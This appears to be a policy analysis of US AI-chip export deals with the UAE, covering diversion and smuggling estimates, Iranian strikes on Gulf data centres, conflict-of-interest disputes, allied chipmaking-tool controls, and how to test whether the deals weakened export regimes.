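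The supplier can apply pressure faster where American companies run the data centres, because those companies can cut off customers' access the same day. This makes Sacks's point about American operators more important for security than his point about global standards. This power is limited because the host government controls the land, the electricity and the police. The companies also cannot cut off access to chips that G42 or an Emirati ministry runs for itself.

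A halt would hurt the United States as well. Nvidia would lose sales, and Washington would risk losing the promised investment and military partnership it cited as reasons for the deal. The more a supplier gets from a partner, the less reason the partner has to believe a threat to cut it off. Shipping in small batches reduces this problem because the supplier can delay one shipment without ending the relationship. BIS gave up this option for G42 in July 2026, apart from the April 2027 deadline.

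### Ties to China and attacks by Iran

Critics of the deals object that Gulf governments are deepening their economic, military and technological ties with China and Russia. Even a partner that kept every pledge for years could become a problem if its loyalties shifted, because the supplier could not take back the chips already in use there.

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon's sites in both countries were still offline half a year later. In Bahrain, Amazon had run out of ways to recover data that customers had not moved in time.

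Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that the strikes did not end the region's ambitions, and construction so far supports him. By October, work on more than $100 billion of Gulf projects had generally continued despite a sharp rise in insurance costs, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Tahir Gok, a data-centre consultant, thought at the start of the year that the region was ahead of Europe in growth, but he now advises waiting to see.

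The balance of gains and costs depends heavily on whether Iran strikes again. In March its Revolutionary Guards named 18 companies as potential targets, including G42. In October the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, threatened governments and funds that give land, energy or money to AI companies he considers complicit in attacks on Iran. By that reasoning, a Gulf state could become a target just by hosting American AI companies.

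The UAE is revising its plan for the 5-gigawatt campus after Iranian attacks, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). One option, still undecided, is a network of data centres across the country, according to EnterpriseAM. Spreading out the chips would reduce the damage from any single strike, but inspectors would lose much of the advantage of having them in a few large buildings. After an attack, an owner could also report diverted chips as destroyed. A deal for a region at risk of war should therefore require the owner to keep the wreckage until inspectors have matched it to serial numbers.

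### The dispute over the Trump family's business with the UAE

The July 2026 rule revived the dispute over Emirati national security adviser Sheikh Tahnoon's investment in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. In financial disclosures released in June 2026, Trump reported receiving $263 million from the sale of the 49 percent stake, which was one of his largest sources of income in 2025.

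MGX, the Emirati investor whose licence applications BIS promised to review favourably, used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold the value of a dollar, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The issuer of a stablecoin typically invests the dollars behind it and keeps the interest. At an assumed 4 percent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the coins stayed in use.

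At a House hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official who oversees BIS, replied that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty executives. He called the upgrade one of the administration's most significant achievements. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

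No public evidence shows that the UAE got the chips because of the money. It was already lobbying for them under President Biden, whose administration licensed Microsoft's first shipments there before Tahnoon bought the stake. The war may also explain the timing of the upgrade. But Kessler could speak only for his own conversations, and the promise to MGX is hard to explain as general policy, because BIS made no such promise to any other company in the rule.

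The payments do some strategic harm even if they influenced nobody. A threat to stop supply works only if the partner believes it, and Abu Dhabi has reason to doubt a threat from a president whose family does business with its national security adviser. Having officials outside the White House decide on each approval, and publishing the reasons, would reduce that doubt.

### What the deals cost with other allies

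Chatham House warns that partners cannot base their plans on American chip policy, because the United States restricted exports under one president and used them to bargain under the next. It advises partners to spread their digital infrastructure across like-minded countries instead of relying on systems they do not control. An ally that sees the UAE obtain better terms through investment and military help has the same reason to hedge, or to bargain for better terms itself.

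Washington needs these allies to keep its advantage over Huawei. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's weakness mainly to what Chinese factories cannot buy, including the most advanced lithography machines. Huawei's 2025 chips also relied on memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's stockpile of that memory to run out this year. ITIF opposes most limits on chip sales but wants the United States to keep the controls on chipmaking machines that it shares with Japan and the Netherlands. If Japan and the Netherlands loosened their controls, China could make more and better chips, and Gulf buyers would gain the alternative supplier they now mostly lack.

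## Testing whether a deal has weakened a regime

Testing whether a chip deal has weakened shared controls means comparing what other governments did before and after it, then estimating how much of the change would have happened anyway. The UAE deal is the natural test case because it has gone further than any other chip deal and produced more public documents.

### Setting up the comparison

An analyst first has to decide which controls the deal might have weakened. Damage to the Wassenaar Arrangement would show up in its control list and membership. Damage to the informal alignment among supplier countries would show up in how the Dutch, Japanese and other allied governments license chips and chipmaking tools. If the concern is a future AI agreement, nobody can measure the harm yet.

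The baseline should end before anyone could have reacted to the deal. For India's nuclear exemption, that means July 2005, when President Bush made his promise, rather than the vote three years later. For the UAE, it means early May 2025, just before the framework. The July 2026 rule needs a second baseline because it went well beyond the earlier approvals.

The May 2025 date has an awkward feature. In the same week, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so a later change could come from either decision. A comparison country helps to separate them. Malaysia also escaped the Diffusion Rule's caps that month, but it got no chip deal like the UAE's. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of chips going missing in the UAE rose from 2 to 5 percent after the deal, while Malaysia's share rose from 4 to 6 percent. The estimated effect of the deal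 is then

(5 − 2) − (6 − 4) = 1 percentage point,

and not 3. This works only if the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Smugglers may upset that assumption. If a dealer moved from Kuala Lumpur to Dubai because BIS began requiring licences for Malaysia in November 2026, the UAE's figure would rise and Malaysia's would fall, although the UAE deal had not changed.

Comparing the share of chips smuggled is also safer than comparing the total, because the total can rise simply because the market grows. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If smugglers took a constant 3 percent of a market growing that fast, they would move more than six times as much computing power after two years, even if no country changed its controls.

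### The data and their blind spots

| Data | What they help to test | What they cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Public requests by other buyers | Whether the deal led others to demand equal terms | Private requests, or whether a precedent was the real reason |
| Published rules and agreements | Whether criteria or favour decides access, and whether later deals copy the strict terms | Secret conditions and unpublished refusals |
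| Allied licensing rules and toolmakers' sales | Whether other suppliers are copying the exception | Unannounced changes in how officials decide applications |
| Control-list changes and membership applications | Whether states still see a reason to join a regime and keep up with it | Enforcement, and states that never bothered to apply |
| US licence statistics | Whether BIS refuses or delays risky sales | Shipments that no longer need a licence |
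| Court cases and seizures | Leakage, and the recipient's own enforcement | Undetected smuggling, and recent smuggling |
| Trade records | Leakage of hardware | False declarations and remote use |
| Audits after delivery | Whether the recipient keeps its pledges | Chips missing from the inspector's list |

Licence statistics are the measure most likely to mislead in the case of the UAE. Approved recipients there no longer need licences for AI chips, so the number of licences may fall while chip exports rise.

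Court cases become public months after the shipments they concern. American prosecutors say the Super Micro defendants sent servers worth $510 million to China in April and May 2025, but they did not announce charges until March 2026. With a similar delay, a case about the chips that reached G42 in the spring of 2026 would become public around March 2027.

Trade records can be wrong about where chips end up. Nvidia reported 22 percent of its chip revenue as sales to Singapore, but customers there used only 1 percent of the chips, according to 2025 figures in HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most went straight to other countries.

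### Who has asked for the UAE's terms

The UAE reportedly cited India's upgraded status in its lobbying. This is the best evidence that one exception leads to another, but it concerns the effect of India's upgrade, not the UAE's. The precedent was also not enough on its own, since Hindustan Times reports that Emirati officials got a warmer reception only after the war with Iran began.

To test whether the UAE deal has weakened the regime, an analyst needs to look for requests made since July 2026 that cite the deal. Saudi Arabia is the obvious country to watch, because the July rule gave the UAE a status that neither Saudi Arabia nor Israel has, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. No Saudi demand for the same status appears to be public, though Saudi Arabia could be asking in private, as the UAE did.

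India has little reason to ask for a deal, since most Indian companies can already buy AI chips without a licence or a place on an approved list. The same is true of most European countries, whose current dispute with the US government is about chipmaking tools.

Singapore has come closest to seeking a deal. On 17 November, the day after BIS announced its new licence requirement, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check companies there. The two countries agreed to work on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply with the new rule. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia mentioned the UAE in their reported remarks. Singapore is offering inspections, which the published terms of the UAE's deal lack. If Washington accepts them in return for easier licensing, the next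 deal will be stricter than the UAE's on diversion.

### The 2023 alignment on chipmaking tools

The United States acted alone when it restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, hoping the Netherlands and Japan would follow. Both agreed to do so in late January 2023. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* cites people who knew the terms as saying that the two countries would restrict exports of their own advanced lithography machines and stop their companies from "backfilling", or selling China substitutes for the tools that American firms could no longer supply.

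The three governments kept the details quiet, partly to avoid Chinese retaliation, and some officials called the result an understanding rather than a deal. CSIS noted that the Dutch government might never publish certain changes, such as a switch from case-by-case review of license applications to a presumption of denial. An outsider can therefore read the Dutch control list and still not know how strictly officials apply it.

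The alignment between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands was incomplete from the start. Kilcrease called it a political success in a 2025 interview, *Choking on Export Controls?*, because the three governments had jointly imposed controls over a China-specific concern in peacetime and outside the multilateral regimes. But Japan and the Netherlands never matched every American control, including the one on citizens working in advanced Chinese chip factories. An analyst who took perfect agreement as the baseline would blame later events for gaps that already existed in 2023.

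The controls still grew closer the following year. In September 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government would replace Washington in licensing two of its lithography machine models, because the Netherlands had updated its own rules. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, cites this as proof that negotiation works.

The United States updated its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment yearly from 2022, but then made no substantive change between December 2024 and mid-2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. American toolmakers may not service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, while the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies do so, a gap that also predates the Gulf deals.

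ASML's sales show no sign that the UAE deal made the Dutch more permissive. Chinese buyers' share of its equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024, before the UAE framework, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its total sales in 2026, down from 29.1 percent in 2025. That fall does not prove Dutch restraint, because China's share would also drop from 29 to 20 percent if ASML's total sales grew by 45 percent while Chinese customers spent the same amount as before.

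### What the MATCH Act would compel

The MATCH Act would force allies to go further. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two main controls in the bill. One would ban exports of deep-ultraviolet immersion machines, the second most advanced class of lithography machine, to anywhere in China. The other would create a presumption of denial for license applications covering equipment, spare parts and servicing at any facility of five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

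The Senate text of the MATCH Act gives allies 150 days to adopt comparable controls, extendable by up to 90 days, while the House text allows 240 days from the start. If an ally does not comply, the Commerce Department would extend American controls to its companies through the foreign direct product rule. According to Eastland, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act are both due to go into the annual defence bill. Congress has not yet passed that bill.

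Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing in November that his government was focused on stopping the act. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that allies should discuss and agree on export controls rather than impose them on one another, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* (roughly, "Europe faces a new trade conflict with the US"). ASML's finance chief estimates that a full ban on servicing would cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent.

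The reasons these governments give are useful evidence. The Dutch object to losing control of their own licensing and to the cost for ASML. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) adds the complaint that Washington has a double standard, wanting ASML to hold back while American firms such as Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. None of these objections concerns the Gulf. If an American exception has made allies less cooperative, it is more likely to be the January 2026 rule on sales to China. Even that exception now has somewhat less effect, because Nvidia says it has stopped selling the H200 there.

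Lewis's CEPA article gives a broader reason for European reluctance. Governments there worry more about Russia than about China, and they distrust an administration that has spent a year attacking NATO. They would have this reason to refuse even if no chips had gone to Abu Dhabi.

Opposing a stricter rule is also different from loosening an existing one. No Dutch or Japanese decision to ease licensing because of the chip deals appears to be public, and the EU has meanwhile tightened its controls on AI chips.

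The act will make later evidence harder to interpret. If the Netherlands tightens its rules in 2027, it may do so only because the United States compelled it. If it refuses to cooperate, the act will be a more obvious cause than the UAE deal.

### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

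Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. It then adjusted this total down for allegations that might be false and up for undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each one handles, which gave about 700,000. It combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first.

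The range is so wide because it allows for undetected cases. With 200,000 smuggled chips known for certain, the true total would be 250,000 if investigators had found 80 percent of the trade, and 2 million if they had found 10 percent. Epoch AI considers both rates plausible. Its middle value of 25 percent is influenced by detection rates for tax evasion.

Other estimates are just as uncertain. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts that power figure to as many as 1.5 million B200 chips, assuming it covers only the chips themselves. If it also covers cooling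 and networking, each chip accounts for about 2 kilowatts and the number falls to 750,000.

#### The cases and where they lead

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the chips that Epoch AI counted from allegations, and both run through Southeast Asia. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that a company in the region bought $2.5 billion worth of servers and that most of its orders went on to China. In the other, the Singapore company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Megaspeed says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that its business was lawful.

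Customs figures are also possible evidence of smuggling through the region. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so might differences in how countries record trade. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, and exporting countries record where they think the goods are going. Servers assembled in Malaysia and sold through a third country could therefore appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China.

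Some Chinese developers train models on chips in other countries instead of bringing the chips into China. Engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home (Fortune, 2025). In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation cites a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. Estimates of chip smuggling leave out such cases because no chip enters China.

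A new technique can detect whether a published model was trained on restricted chips. Training starts from random numbers, and the way a chip generates them depends on how many processor cores it has. The non-profit Unemployment Labs recovered traces of these numbers from six Chinese models released since April 2026 and matched them to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, as Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reports. The method correctly identified the chips used for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It identifies the type of chip but not its location, so a model trained on G42's GB300s would look the same as one trained on GB300s in Thailand.

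#### Any link to a country with a deal?

Epoch AI does not identify any of its cases as Emirati. The American non-profit C4ADS traced $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, Malaysia and India, which is in Country Group A:5, between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. That is a tiny share of the trade, though C4ADS (2026) warns that its findings almost certainly understate diversion.

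Smugglers can also exploit a favoured country without its help. Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 servers, 74 of which reached China, and say that the group declared Japan as the destination. Naming a buyer who needs no licence attracts fewer questions. Smugglers could use G42's name in the same way, even if G42 did nothing wrong.

The lack of Emirati cases is only weak evidence that the deal has caused no leakage. Epoch AI's estimate ends in December 2025, about five months before the UAE confirmed G42's first delivery. An updated estimate might not help much, because G42's whole first approval equals at most about 130,000 H100s, a tenth of the width of Epoch AI's range.

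How much comfort to take from silence depends on the chance that someone would have noticed a leak. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent suspicion that chips are leaking from the UAE, and thinks that a leak would have come to light by now with a probability of 25 percent. After hearing of no cases, the analyst should lower the suspicion to

(0.20 × 0.75) ÷ (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) ≈ 0.16.

If inspectors instead ran a random audit with a 95 percent chance of exposing a leak and found nothing, the estimated probability of a leak would fall to about 1 percent.

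### Whether recipients tightened their own controls

In the July 2026 rule, BIS calls the UAE "a regional leader" in controlling strategic trade, but BIS was defending its own decision and gave no figures for refused licences, seizures or prosecutions. The updated Emirati control lists are also weak evidence, because some of the work on them predates the framework. No Emirati prosecution over AI chips appears to be public.

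Malaysia, by comparison, tightened its law under the threat of losing access, without a deal like the UAE's. In March 2025 its trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules, according to Fortune (2025). That July, The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand* relayed a report that Washington was drafting restrictions on both countries. The same month, Malaysia's trade ministry began to require a permit for exporting or transshipping American AI chips. This evidently did not satisfy BIS, which imposed its licence requirement in November 2026.

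Singapore has gone further in enforcement. In February 2025, its police and customs service began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed. Singapore let American officials check Megaspeed's site that June. It has also barred Alice Huang, a businesswoman it investigated along with the company, from returning to the country.

If Emirati enforcement has improved since May 2025, the deal may not be the cause. Two governments without such a deal also acted, and US pressure on the whole chip trade could have had the same effect in the UAE.

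### Other explanations for a weaker regime

Russia's veto is enough to explain why the Wassenaar list has no entry for AI chips and why membership looks less attractive. If the UAE deal had done further damage, members would probably have stopped agreeing even on routine changes after May 2025. But they agreed on several that December, and the next chance to check is the plenary due in December 2026.

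American policy reversals are a stronger rival explanation for any loss of trust among allies. The United States dropped the Diffusion Rule and opened a route for chip sales to China. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) also paused a rule that extended US controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. In June 2026, the United States briefly cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models. Comparing reactions across countries may help to separate these causes. A reaction to the UAE deal should be strongest in the Gulf and in countries that compete with it for data centres, while a general loss of trust in the United States should be just as visible in Japan and the Netherlands.

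Demand for chips makes trade figures hard to interpret. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 percent from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. This surge came two months before the UAE framework. Malaysia was building data centres, buyers were rushing to beat the Diffusion Rule and smugglers were active, and any of these could have contributed to the increase.

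Smuggling may also fall for reasons unrelated to any deal. Zawya's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports* describes stricter checks by Nvidia in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Several prosecutions have also disrupted large smuggling networks.

Secrecy can hide evidence that a deal weakened a regime as well as evidence that it did not. The unpublished conditions on G42's chips might be strict, and Washington might have turned away several governments that wanted the same terms. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy conclude that it is unclear what the United States got in return for the July rule. Where secrecy keeps the relevant evidence out of the public record, the right verdict is "unknown" rather than "no effect".

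### A verdict on the UAE deal

The deal has clearly moved American policy on the UAE towards favour and away from common criteria. The text of the July rule includes BIS's reasons, the lack of a minimum standard for companies and the promise to MGX, so this evidence stands whatever else might explain the change. The shift does not yet extend to the whole American system, because under the November 2026 rule BIS will judge applications for five countries partly by their export controls and their cooperation on enforcement. No government has publicly given up improving its controls because of the deal.

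The earliest useful observation will come on 6 April 2027, when the approval for G42 and Core42 expires unless BIS acts. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) reports the view of June Park, a political economist, that Abu Dhabi is more likely to hold on to its status than to restructure the companies for it. If BIS renews the approval and publishes evidence of how G42 handled its chips, G42's conduct will have counted in the decision. A renewal without reasons, or in return for a change of ownership alone, would strengthen the case that approvals depend on favour.

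| Possible effect of the UAE deal | Verdict, December 2026 | What would change it by 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Other buyers demand equal terms and get them | Unknown. No public request cites the deal. | Supported if Saudi Arabia or another buyer cites the UAE and gets licence-free chips on terms no stricter. Contradicted if Washington refuses such requests or asks for more. |
| Other suppliers copy the exception | Contradicted so far. The EU tightened its list, and no ally has publicly loosened controls because of the deal. | Supported if the Netherlands or Japan eases licences for chipmaking tools and cites the Gulf sales, and not just the MATCH Act. |
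| Favour replaces common criteria | Supported for the UAE's own treatment, unknown for other countries | Weakened if BIS publishes a minimum standard and refuses a friendly company that fails it |
| Barred users get chips or computing time through the UAE | Unknown. No public case, but no published audit either. | Supported by a prosecution or a serial-number trace that leads to an approved recipient. Contradicted by a clean random audit of about 600 chips, together with a check of customer records. |
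| Regime membership loses its value | Unknown. The UAE gained A:5 status without joining a regime, but Russia's veto had already made membership less attractive. | Supported if a candidate drops its application, or a member stops updating its lists, and points to the UAE. Contradicted if the UAE itself applies to join. |
| The UAE enforces stronger export controls | Unknown. It has updated its lists, partly through work that began before the framework. | Supported if Emirati authorities refuse or prosecute chip exports they would previously have let through |
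| The deal becomes a model for stricter ones | Unknown. BIS withdrew the draft rule that borrowed its terms. | Supported if a later agreement publishes audit rights and limits on resale. Contradicted if later buyers get the approved list without them. |
| Access secures compliance that a ban would not | Unknown. G42 announced its tracking system before the first chips arrived. | Supported if G42 keeps the system running through its next upgrade and lets inspectors test it. Contradicted if G42 drops it once its approval is permanent. |
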